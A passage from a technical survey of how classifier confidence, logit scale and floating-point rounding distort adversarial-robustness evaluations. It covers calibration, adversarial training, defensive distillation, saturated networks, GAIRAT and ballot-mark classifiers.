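| Overconfident, temperature search | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.90% | 21.06% |
| Underconfident | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Underconfident, calibration | 31.52% | 21.89% | 27.58% | 31.52% |
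| Underconfident, temperature search | 31.44% | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% |

Overconfidence tripled the measured robust accuracy under two of the attacks. Underconfidence had a smaller effect, and none under BAE. Raina and colleagues attribute the failures to the narrow range of confidence values, which gives the search a very noisy signal, and they discuss the result as a case of masked gradients. But the attacks use scores, so confidence saturation must also be able to weaken an attack that never computes a gradient. A gradient-free attack is therefore a good check for this problem only if its score does not also saturate, and logit differences would be a safer score than softmax probabilities.

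Rounding probably plays a large part here. With two classes, the probability of the true class rises with the gap between the logits, so in exact arithmetic, a search that ranks edits by this probability would rank them the same way at every temperature. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability can round to 1 both before and after several different edits, making them all appear equally useless. Resolution is also poor near 50%. Representable numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a confidence of 50.00007% is only about 12 steps from an even split. Attacks that combine the probability with other quantities can depend on the temperature in further ways.

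### Why calibration repaired only the overconfident version

Calibration brought the overconfident classifier back to almost exactly the original results. It changed little for the underconfident one, and the measured robust accuracy even rose under PWWS. Raina and colleagues tentatively suggest that the optimiser had a narrower target range, since the right temperature for an underconfident model lies between 0 and 1, while for an overconfident model it can be anywhere above 1.

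A rough calculation suggests a more specific cause, that the calibration loss is itself almost flat. A confidence of 50.00007% corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.000003, so the right temperature is around one millionth. At a temperature of 1, the slope of the calibration loss is only about a millionth. Raina and colleagues used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps. Starting from 1, plain gradient descent with these settings would move the temperature by less than 0.0001.

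The overconfident version does not have this difficulty because it misclassifies about 11% of the reviews, often with near-certainty, and each confident mistake adds a large loss that pushes the temperature up. Temperature search avoids the flat loss because it compares attack results at different temperatures and needs no slope, but it has to run the attack many times.

### Overconfidence that arose in training

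Raina and colleagues came across the effect while testing DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training from computer vision. Their DDi-AT text classifier had an average confidence of 99.97% and kept 66.73% accuracy against DeepWordBug. After calibration, it kept 22.89%, close to the ordinary classifier's 20.11%. They traced the overconfidence to a step that normalises the gradient during training. Adding this step to standard training gave similar accuracy under attack, 59.10% before calibration and 21.11% after. The change in training, without any later rescaling, pushed the logits to a scale that disrupted the attacks.

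Adversarial examples made on the ordinary classifier also reduced the DDi-AT model's accuracy, but by less than the temperature remedies did. An evaluator who relied on transferred examples alone would still have overestimated the model's robustness.

Some differences remained after calibration. Raina and colleagues trained classifiers with the temperature set to 200 to encourage the network to push its logits further apart. Compared with standard training, both with gradient normalisation, calibrated accuracy rose from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug and from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler, while clean accuracy fell by one point. They consider the gain genuine, and it is at least too large to dismiss as uncorrected overconfidence. However, they report these figures only for attacks that search by scores, and after calibration rather than temperature search, so a stronger attack might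 still reduce the gain.

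## Measurements of confidence after standard and adversarial training

Standard and adversarial training produce considerably different logit scales, and how much the effects of rescaling matter in a real evaluation depends on those scales.

### Why training widens logit gaps

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the cross-entropy loss in terms of the gaps between logits:

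$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = \log\left(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i - z_y}\right)$$

This loss falls whenever the true logit moves further ahead. With two classes, a gap of 2 in favour of the true class gives a loss of 0.127, a gap of 5 gives 0.0067 and a gap of 10 gives 0.000045. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can therefore lower its loss just by scaling up its logits. The loss is positive for any finite gap, so in practice the gaps grow until training ends or something else, such as weight decay, limits them.

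Mistakes also hold the gaps back, because a larger gap makes a wrong prediction more costly. Suppose a two-class network has a gap of the same size $\Delta$ on every image and is wrong on a share $r$ of them. Its average loss is lowest when its confidence equals its accuracy, which means

$$\Delta = \log \frac{1 - r}{r}$$

With 5% errors the best gap is 2.94, with 40% errors it is 0.41, and with no errors there is no finite best gap.

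Adversarial training minimises the same loss on perturbed images. The minimum is still unreachable, because a network that classified every perturbed image correctly could lower the loss further by widening its logit gaps. But the attack moves many images close to or across a class boundary, and a large logit scale increases the loss on those images. In the two-class example, the network's confidence would settle at its accuracy on perturbed images, which is lower than its accuracy on clean ones, so adversarial training could leave it underconfident on clean images. The example is simplified, since real networks can have different gaps on different images.

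### Logit gaps in ResNet-18 networks

In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-18 networks after standard training and after adversarial training with ten PGD steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. They trained three networks of each kind for 200 epochs. For most of their analysis they used the adversarially trained network from epoch 40, which had a clean accuracy of 74.0% and a robust accuracy of 41.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.5% and 0.00% for the standard network. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, first running the version that uses the cross-entropy loss, then running the version that uses the DLR loss on the images the network still classified correctly.

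On CIFAR-10, the gap between the standard network's two largest logits was large on average, and its distribution was nearly symmetric. For the adversarially trained network, the distribution peaked at zero, and few gaps exceeded 5. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, although the standard network's average gap was smaller than on CIFAR-10, which Seguin and colleagues attributed to the harder task.

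After epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped, the adversarially trained network's gaps on training images grew to resemble those of the standard network, while its gaps on test images remained small. We would expect this from the loss once a network starts to fit its perturbed training images, and Seguin and colleagues connect it with the overfitting that other researchers have seen at the same stage. The confidence of an adversarially trained network therefore depends on the checkpoint, and measuring it on training images can give the wrong impression of its confidence on the test images that an evaluator attacks.

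Standard and adversarially trained networks were also confident about different images. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by confidence and counted those whose rank differed between two networks by more than half the maximum possible difference. This was 11.8% of images when they compared standard with adversarially trained networks, and about 1.1% when they compared two adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained networks gave higher confidence to objects on plain backgrounds. Ranking by logit values gave similar results, and rescaling a network's logits cannot change that ranking. If an evaluator rescaled one network to match the other's average confidence, the two would therefore still have quite different confidence on many of the attacked images.

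### Do small gaps make a network robust?

Within the adversarially trained network, images with larger gaps survived the attacks more often, so a small gap offered no protection to the individual image. Seguin and colleagues nevertheless argue that small gaps overall are necessary for robustness, and they support this with a mathematical model. They keep the largest logit that a network gives each training image and replace the others with values that minimise an approximation to cross-entropy. They then estimate how these simplified logits respond to a single gradient step of fixed length. For a network without training errors, the change in a gap $g$ is

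$$\delta g = -\Omega\, g^2$$

to first order, where $\Omega$ is a non-negative number that depends on the training inputs and the perturbation budget. Networks with large gaps should then be much more fragile than networks with small ones. With training errors the formula has further terms, all of which shrink the gap as well.

The quadratic relation cannot hold for gaps that differ only in logit scale. Multiplying all logits by 10 makes any perturbation change the gap by 10 times as much, while the formula predicts 100 times as much. The model may describe networks that differ in other ways, but it is not evidence that confidence itself makes a network fragile.

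Seguin and colleagues' experiments with student networks are more informative. They altered the adversarially trained network's logits on clean CIFAR-10 images in different ways, then trained each student to reproduce one of the altered versions.

| Logits that the student learned to copy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Largest logit kept, other nine shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
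| Same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust network's values, standard network's class order | 87.86% | 0.00% |

The last student learned from targets with exactly the robust network's small gaps, but with the classes in the order that a standard network would put them. Training towards these small gaps did not stop the two attacks from breaking every image, so the student had no measurable robustness. Copying a robust model's confidence is evidently not enough to copy its robustness. However, Seguin and colleagues do not report how confident the finished student was on test images, so its gaps may have been larger than those in its targets.

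### Confident errors near the data

Adversarial training should make confident mistakes rare even where it leaves many hesitant ones. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, prove a simple version of this. If a wrong class has a probability of at least $p$, the true class has at most $1-p$, and the cross-entropy is at least $-\log(1-p)$. When the average worst-case loss within the budget is $\rho$, the share of images with such an error nearby can therefore be at most

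$$\frac{\rho}{-\log(1-p)}$$

For an average loss of 0.5, the bound is 72% at $p = 0.5$, 22% at $p = 0.9$ and 11% at $p = 0.99$. The proof requires the true worst-case loss on the distribution the images come from, but training only approximates this loss on a finite set of images.

To test the prediction, Wu and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially, and a standard version of it. On 300 random test images, they ran a Carlini and Wagner attack modified to look for wrong predictions with at least 90% confidence, within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.030. They found such predictions for 277 images on the standard network and 26 on the adversarially trained one. A better search might have found more, so 26 is a minimum. Wu and colleagues also calculate, at a 90% statistical confidence level, that the true rate for the adversarially trained network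 is at most 18.7%, but this accounts only for the choice of images, not for errors that the attack missed.

In another test they measured confidence on clean images that each network classified correctly. The adversarially trained column gives a range over several runs.

| Confidence of at least | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.2% of images | 86.7% to 90.0% |
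| 0.95 | 96.2% | 82.5% to 86.0% |
| 0.99 | 92.6% | 72.6% to 76.5% |

The adversarially trained network is less confident, but about three-quarters of these images still reach a confidence of 0.99, which requires a gap of at least 4.6 between the two largest logits. In the ResNet-18 of Seguin and colleagues, few gaps exceeded 5. The networks differ in architecture and training, and the images of Wu and colleagues were all correctly classified, so we can't say which difference matters most. But we can't assume that all adversarially trained networks share one typical level of confidence. The table also doesn't show how many images were confident enough to cause rounding errors, since the 32-bit rounding threshold is far above 0.99.

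Wu and colleagues then tried rejecting any image with a confidence below 0.99. With a budget of 0.010, their attack found errors on 11% of the robust network's images, and rejection reduced this to 0.0%. With a budget of 0.030, close to the one used in training, rejection only reduced the share from 34.7% to 16.0%. Rejection also discarded about a quarter of the clean images that the robust network classified correctly. On the standard network, with a budget of 0.010, the attack still found errors that were not rejected on 98.9% of images.

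### Lower confidence and better calibration

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. Lowering a model's confidence improves its calibration only if the confidence was too high.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, measured both properties in 71 published robust models. They paired each with a model of the same architecture, trained without attacks or extra data. Some of the robust models had used extra data, so those pairs differ in more than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust models were generally less confident in both their correct and incorrect predictions. The standard models were highly confident even when they were wrong. Under PGD, they were often more confident in their wrong predictions than in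 their few correct ones.

Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions, $o$, and underconfidence as the average shortfall from 1 on correct predictions, $u$. For a model with accuracy $a$,

$$o\,(1 - a) - u\,a = \text{average confidence} - a$$

For example, a standard model might be right on 95% of images, with an average confidence of 99.5% when right and 90% when wrong. Its overall average confidence would be 4 percentage points above its accuracy. A robust model might be right on 85% of images, with average confidences of 70% and 50%. Its overconfidence score would be lower, at 0.5 rather than 0.9, but its overall average confidence would be 18 points below its accuracy. Scaling down the logits far enough would reduce any ten-class model's overconfidence score to about 0.1 without correcting any of its predictions. Grabinski and colleagues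 make the suitably limited claim that robust models are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

Grabinski and colleagues' figures for expected calibration error (ECE), normally the average difference between confidence and accuracy, are harder to use. For CIFAR-10, they report a mean ECE on clean images of 0.67 for the standard models and 0.19 for the robust ones. A model with 95% accuracy that is overconfident at every confidence level can have an ordinary ECE of at most 0.05, because its confidence cannot exceed 1. Their general definition of ECE includes an exponent, and a high exponent would give the worst-calibrated predictions the most weight, which might explain the 0.67. On CIFAR-100 under PGD, the mean ECE was almost the same for standard models (0.22) and robust ones (0.23), but Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE means little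 at such low accuracies. The confidence measurements, which cover models published by 2022, are safer to rely on than the ECE averages.

### Architecture, activation functions and label smoothing

Architecture can affect confidence more than adversarial training does. Four of the CIFAR-10 models, two designs each with and without adversarial training, were much less confident than the rest. One design used hypersphere embedding, which normalises features and weights, and the other was an ensemble of three pretrained networks. Grabinski and colleagues judged the four models underconfident when right and comparatively confident when wrong. Yu and Xu found logit gaps below about 1 in a hypersphere-embedding model, which is consistent with low confidence because such gaps limit it to about 73%.

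Grabinski and colleagues also looked at two components that they or other researchers had designed for robustness. One is a pooling layer that removes high frequencies before shrinking the image, and the other is an activation function whose shape the network learns. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well confidence separates correct from wrong predictions. The AUC is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. At 0.5, confidence separates them no better than chance, and below 0.5, wrong predictions tend to have higher confidence than correct ones.

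| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant, standard | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| Same, robust, ordinary pooling | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| Same, robust, new pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| Same, robust, ordinary activation | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Same, robust, learned activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

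Both components are associated with slightly better separation of correct from incorrect predictions, but the robust models compared also differed in training method, so the components may not be the cause. On clean images, the standard models are more confident than the robust ones but separate correct from incorrect predictions at least as well. A model's confidence can therefore be poorly calibrated and still distinguish its correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

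The robust group includes the networks trained with TRADES, but its averages do not show the effect of TRADES alone. Yu and Xu's TRADES network had gaps of up to 10, which allow a confidence of up to 99.995%, so TRADES does not guarantee low confidence.

Label smoothing lowers confidence more directly. It replaces the target probability of 1 with something like 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of nine others. Cross-entropy then reaches its minimum at a finite gap between the true-class logit and the others, here $\log 91$ or about 4.5, so training no longer favours ever larger logits. Seguin and colleagues cite several studies in which label smoothing obscured the gradients and gave robustness against only a small set of attacks. Reducing the logits to a moderate size therefore does not guarantee that gradient attacks will work well.

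### Comparing models with different confidence

Standard and adversarially trained networks differ in confidence as well as robustness, so comparing them with cross-entropy PGD could misstate the benefit of adversarial training. Rounding errors at large logit gaps would make the standard network look too robust, which would understate the benefit. Poorly directed gradients at small gaps would overstate it by making the adversarially trained network look too robust.

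None of the confidence measurements shows that an attack missed adversarial examples that existed. The standard networks of Seguin and colleagues were highly confident, yet their accuracy under attack still fell to 0.00%. The attack could not have done better on those networks at that budget, though a smaller budget might reveal a weakness in it. Errors of a point or two matter more when comparing two adversarially trained networks, which can have similar robust accuracy but, as the examples above suggest, very different confidence. Showing that an attack failed requires a second result, such as adversarial examples within the same budget for images that the first attack did not cause the network to misclassify.

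### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) provides such results for an unusual training method. The network picks a class, half of the time by sampling from its own output and half of the time uniformly at random. A correct pick earns a reward of 1 and raises the log-probability of the true class, while a wrong pick produces no update. The average update is therefore the ordinary cross-entropy update multiplied by the chance of a correct pick. With ten classes, this chance rises from 0.05 to 0.55 as the network's probability for the true class rises from 0 to 1. Training still pushes the network towards higher confidence, but it gives less weight to images whose true class has a low predicted probability.

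On CIFAR-10, a six-layer convolutional network trained this way had a clean accuracy of 88.50%, compared with 90.74% after ordinary supervised training. Under 250 steps of $\ell_2$ PGD with a budget of 7.0, its accuracy was 55.77%, and the supervised network's was 5.00%. Other results in the study show that most of this advantage is not real. The table pairs each $\ell_2$ budget with an $\ell_\infty$ budget that is slightly smaller when measured in $\ell_2$ length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, and changing each by 16/255 gives 3.48.

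| PGD attack | Largest possible $\ell_2$ length | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 1.74 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| $\ell_2$, 2.0 | 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| $\ell_2$, 3.5 | 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |

The $\ell_2$ attack at 2.0 can use every perturbation available to the $\ell_\infty$ attack at 8/255, so it should do at least as well, but it left 53 points more accuracy on the reinforcement-learning network. It also missed many examples on the supervised network, at least at the larger budget. Adversarial examples made on the supervised network with the full $\ell_2$ budget of 7.0 reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. Zou and colleagues accept that adversarial examples still exist and that the training only makes them harder to find. AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD left 16.71%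 accuracy on the reinforcement-learning network and 15.42% on the supervised network. They attribute AutoAttack's success to its adaptive optimisation, but ordinary $\ell_\infty$ PGD with a fixed step did just as well.

Zou and colleagues measured the gradient during the $\ell_2$ attack. Its average length was about 0.1 on the reinforcement-learning network and 0.6 on the supervised one, and the cosine between successive gradients was about −0.2 and 0.8 respectively. They conclude that small, unstable gradients make each step weak and unreliable. However, the length should not matter, because $\ell_2$ PGD divides the gradient by it. It could matter if the program puts a lower limit on the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, since very small gradients would then shorten $\ell_2$ steps but not sign steps. The negative cosine could mean that the attack keeps overshooting a nearby maximum, in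 which case a smaller step might help. Zou and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Confidence saturation is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Under attack, the reinforcement-learning network had higher average predictive entropy (more spread-out probabilities) than either the supervised network or one trained with TRADES, which is evidence against general overconfidence. Its average gradient length on clean images was only slightly smaller, at 1.95 against 2.16. But both measurements are averages, and a few misclassified images with large gradients can hide many images with almost none. The share of images with near-zero gradients would be more useful, as would repeating the $\ell_2$ attack with rescaled logits or the margin loss.

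The study's results for supervised ResNet-18 networks also suggest that the attack may have failed. Without adversarial training, the networks kept 46.08% accuracy against the $\ell_2$ attack, or 67.61% with pretraining. Adversarial training lowered these figures to 28.47% and 56.96%. Zou and colleagues attribute the high scores to robustness inherent in the architecture, but a failing attack would explain both the high scores and the drop.

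Adversarial training appears to work better with reinforcement learning than with supervised learning. The reinforcement-learning network kept 36.27% accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD, compared with 24.87% for the supervised network, and 35.4% under the targeted attack, compared with 21.77%. It also did better under the gradient-free Square Attack, with 32.41% compared with 19.55%, which makes gradient masking a less likely explanation for the advantage. However, the reinforcement-learning models trained for 2,000 epochs and the supervised ones for 100, so longer training may account for some of the difference.

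## Case reports: classifiers whose apparent robustness depended on the attack loss

Several published classifiers looked robust until someone changed the attack loss or rescaled the values fed into it. Each adversarial example found this way proves that the earlier attack missed one, so this failure does occur in trained networks. These cases don't show how common it is, because researchers tend to write up the classifiers that break and not the ones on which cross-entropy worked well.

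### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed a defence that trains two networks at a high softmax temperature. The first labels the training images with probabilities, and the second learns to reproduce those probabilities. The second network then makes its predictions at a temperature of 1.

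Returning the temperature to 1 after training makes the second network extremely confident. If training at a temperature of 20 produces a logit gap of 5 after division by 20, softmax receives the undivided gap of 100 when the temperature is 1.

On one of Papernot and colleagues' two networks, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to less than 0.5%, and the gradients it used shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$. If softmax saturation caused all of the shrinkage, that factor corresponds to a logit gap of about 69, well past the point where 32-bit arithmetic rounds the true-class term of the cross-entropy gradient to zero.

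*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that moves every pixel by the whole budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. FGSM ignores the gradient's size, so shrinking the gradient by a factor of $10^{30}$ should not, alone, weaken the attack. Its failure therefore suggested either that rounding had destroyed the gradients' direction or that the network really was more robust.

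Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, ruled out the second explanation in the same month. They shrank the inputs to softmax during the attack and made two other minor changes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the modified attack made the network output the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. They concluded that distilled networks resist targeted attacks no better than unprotected ones. Because they made all three changes together, the 96.4% figure does not isolate the effect of the rescaling.

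In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits directly. Their three attacks, one per distance measure, succeeded on every image tested, for both distilled and undistilled networks. They also broke distilled networks with high-confidence adversarial examples made on another network. These transferred examples need no gradient from the distilled network, so their success is separate evidence that the errors were already there.

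The logit-based attack works because the margin loss does not flatten as the logits grow. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) instead attributes the attack's success to logits not depending on the temperature. They don't once the network is trained, but training at a high temperature enlarges them.

Dropping softmax was sufficient to get past distillation, but not necessary. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler attacks also work, including TGSM, which takes gradient sign steps towards a chosen wrong class. Aiming at a wrong class probably avoids saturation here for the same reason that Lee and Chandrakasan's change of label did.

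### Saturated networks

In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) flattened the gradients inside the network as well as at its output. They took the idea from nerve cells, whose branches are often either fully on or fully off, like switches. They added a training penalty that pushed the units in every layer towards the flat parts of their response curves.

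A sigmoid unit, for example, turns its input $h$ into $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$, a curve that is almost flat where the output is near 0 or 1. The penalty for such a unit was $\sigma(h)(1-\sigma(h))$, which is the slope of the curve. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope at every layer, so training with this penalty directly minimised the factors that a gradient-based attack depends on.

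Nayebi and Ganguli tested the networks on MNIST using FGSM with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25. Ordinary networks kept between 0% and 5.62% accuracy, while the saturated ones kept more than 94%, better than networks trained on adversarial examples. They also reported robustness to targeted iterative attacks. They found that the saturated networks' output probabilities barely changed over large distances in pixel space, and believed this partly explained the robustness. But high confidence alone can also make output probabilities flat.

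In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own versions of that paper's networks and examined the gradients. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network. The rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged.

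To get usable gradients, they reduced the gain of the sigmoid units, the factor that multiplies each unit's input. They computed the FGSM perturbation on this lower-gain copy of the network and then tested it on the original, saturated network. In the ReLU network, the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down the final layer's activations instead.

| Saturated network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradients |
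|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, Nayebi and Ganguli | 97.01% | 94.43% | not tested |
| Sigmoid, Brendel and Bethge | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, Nayebi and Ganguli | 95.24% | 94.59% | not tested |
| ReLU, Brendel and Bethge | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |
| Convolutional, Nayebi and Ganguli | 99.33% | 98.45% | not tested |

Brendel and Bethge also varied the gain of the sigmoid network. The success of FGSM closely followed the share of nonzero gradients, and the attack did very well at gains below 0.001.

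The margin loss would probably have worked on the ReLU network, where softmax was the problem. It might not have worked on the sigmoid network, because its gradient has to pass through the same flat hidden units as the cross-entropy gradient. Changing the attack loss can only help with gradient that is lost between the logits and the loss.

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code and said they could not be certain that the same attack would break the original networks. Their comment also has no results for the convolutional network. Still, a defence needs better evidence than FGSM when two versions of the same one-step attack give results 95 points apart.

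### Geometry-aware reweighting

In the next case, by contrast, the attack improved when the logits became larger. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) weights each training image by the number of PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify it. Images that need fewer steps get more weight in the training loss.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) suspected that the reweighting had made cross-entropy PGD misleading. They attacked Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 and multiplying the logits by factors from 0.01 to 100 during the attack. For comparison, they included ordinary adversarial training and "friendly" adversarial training, which uses milder perturbed images. PGD-20 takes 20 steps from one random start, while PGD+ takes 40 steps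 from each of five starts and counts an image as broken if any step causes an error.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 86.62% | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 88.18% | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 85.49% | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

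At the original logit scale, GAIRAT looked the most robust of the three methods. When each network was attacked at the scale that lowered its accuracy most, GAIRAT was the least robust, by about three percentage points under PGD-20. The other two methods had their lowest accuracy at the original scale, and multiplying their logits by 10 weakened the attack. Running PGD for 200 small steps hardly changed GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer search with the same loss would not have revealed the problem.

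Hitaj and colleagues attribute the improvement from multiplying the logits by 10 to a restored flow of gradients, and they cite Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment in support. But Croce and Hein removed zero gradients by *dividing* the logits. Multiplying them makes saturation more likely, so it can't fix gradients that vanish because of high confidence.

A poor gradient direction at low confidence fits the result better, since scaling up the logits concentrates the attack on the runner-up class. GAIRAT might well produce small logit gaps, because it gives the most weight to images near a class boundary, where a large gap in favour of the wrong class would greatly increase the loss. Hitaj and colleagues did not report the networks' confidence, so this explanation is untested.

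The GAIRAT network had not yet been tested with AutoAttack or the DLR loss. Like any attack result, 43.27% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it is far from zero, and unlike the distilled and saturated networks, GAIRAT appears to have some real robustness.

### Ballot marks: the failure without any defence

In the first three cases, someone had altered the training to make a network robust. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found the same failure in networks that had only learned an easy task, deciding whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. They wanted to know whether a dishonest printer could add faint noise to an empty bubble so that a machine would count it as a vote.

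Each image is 40 by 50 pixels and belongs to one of two classes, mark or non-mark. The dataset Gray-B contains 42,679 images of blank and filled bubbles. Gray-C adds 423,703 "swatches", artificial patches of noise near the boundary between the two classes. Mahmood and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on each dataset:

- a linear support vector machine (SVM)
- SimpleCNN, a convolutional network with three convolutional layers
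- two larger convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20
- two vision transformers, CaiT and Twins

None of this training included a defence.

The networks trained on Gray-B classified at least 99.96% of their training bubbles correctly, so there were few mistakes to limit the logit gaps. Weight decay could still have limited the gaps, but Mahmood and colleagues trained SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 without it.

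To look for zero gradients, they ran 20 steps of cross-entropy PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.00155. They used 500 marks and 500 non-marks that the classifier got right. At each step they checked whether the largest gradient entry was exactly 0. These are the counts for the first step on ordinary bubbles:

| Classifier | Training images | Marks with zero gradient | Non-marks with zero gradient |
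|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Gray-B | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| SimpleCNN | Gray-B | 500 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| ResNet-20 | Gray-B | 500 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| SVM | Gray-C | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| SimpleCNN | Gray-C | 498 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| ResNet-20 | Gray-C | 23 of 500 | 156 of 500 |

Without a random start, the attack never changes an image whose first gradient is zero. A random start might help, but Mahmood and colleagues point out that the gradient can still be zero at later steps.

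The ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B was just as saturated on swatches, a kind of image that was not in its training data. The first gradient was zero for 996 of the 1,000 swatches it classified correctly, so its extreme confidence was evidently not limited to images that closely resembled the training data.

SimpleCNN's non-marks are an exception. After training on Gray-B, the network gave them an average wrong-class probability of $1.4 \times 10^{-21}$, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 48. At that gap, the correct-class term of the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and only the wrong-class term remains. Counting zero gradients does not detect this, because the remaining term is not zero.

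The missing true-class term may matter little here. In a two-class network, every training step changes the weights behind the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, so each logit ends up nearly the negative of the other. Raising the wrong logit then lowers the true one almost automatically. An attacker could not rely on this with more classes.

### Where the zeros came from

Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to the last layer by working through two similar-looking swatches from the mark class by hand. The ResNet-20 classified both correctly.

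| | Swatch A | Swatch B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for mark | 49.218 | 18.516 |
| Logit for non-mark | −48.582 | −18.059 |
| Logit gap | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| Probability of non-mark, exact arithmetic | $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Gradient in the experiment | zero | nonzero |

The computed probabilities for swatch A round to exactly (1, 0). Both terms of the gradient at the logits are then zero, so backpropagation gives a zero gradient at every earlier layer and at the pixels.

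Mahmood and colleagues state that the probability for swatch A underflows, but $3.4 \times 10^{-43}$ is slightly too large to round to zero. The 32-bit format can represent numbers down to $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, with reduced precision below $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. The probability would become zero if the program treats these low-precision numbers as zero, which would lower the underflow threshold from a gap of about 103 to about 87. Alternatively, the gradient may reach zero a little later, when backpropagation multiplies it by other small factors.

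They also blame TensorFloat-32 (TF32), a faster number format that PyTorch uses by default for convolutions on recent Nvidia chips. TF32 stores 10 bits of precision instead of the 23 in the ordinary 32-bit format, but it has the same 8 exponent bits and so covers nearly the same range of sizes. Rounding a logit of 49 to TF32 changes it by at most 0.016, which is tiny compared with a gap of 97.8. Errors from many layers could add up to more, but Mahmood and colleagues did not report a run with TF32 switched off, and they did not test 64-bit numbers. Their hand calculation supports saturation in softmax as the main cause, with TF32 at most making it worse.

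### Cross-entropy against the margin loss on ballots

Mahmood and colleagues then replaced the loss with a version of the DLR loss, removing the denominator because the DLR loss does not work with two classes. The result, which they call a modified DLR loss, is the margin loss.

They ran AutoAttack's version of PGD with both losses on 1,000 correctly classified bubbles per classifier. The table shows robust accuracy for the six classifiers with the largest differences.

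| Classifier | Attack loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN, Gray-B | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| | margin | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-C | cross-entropy | 100% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | margin | 100% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
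| | margin | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
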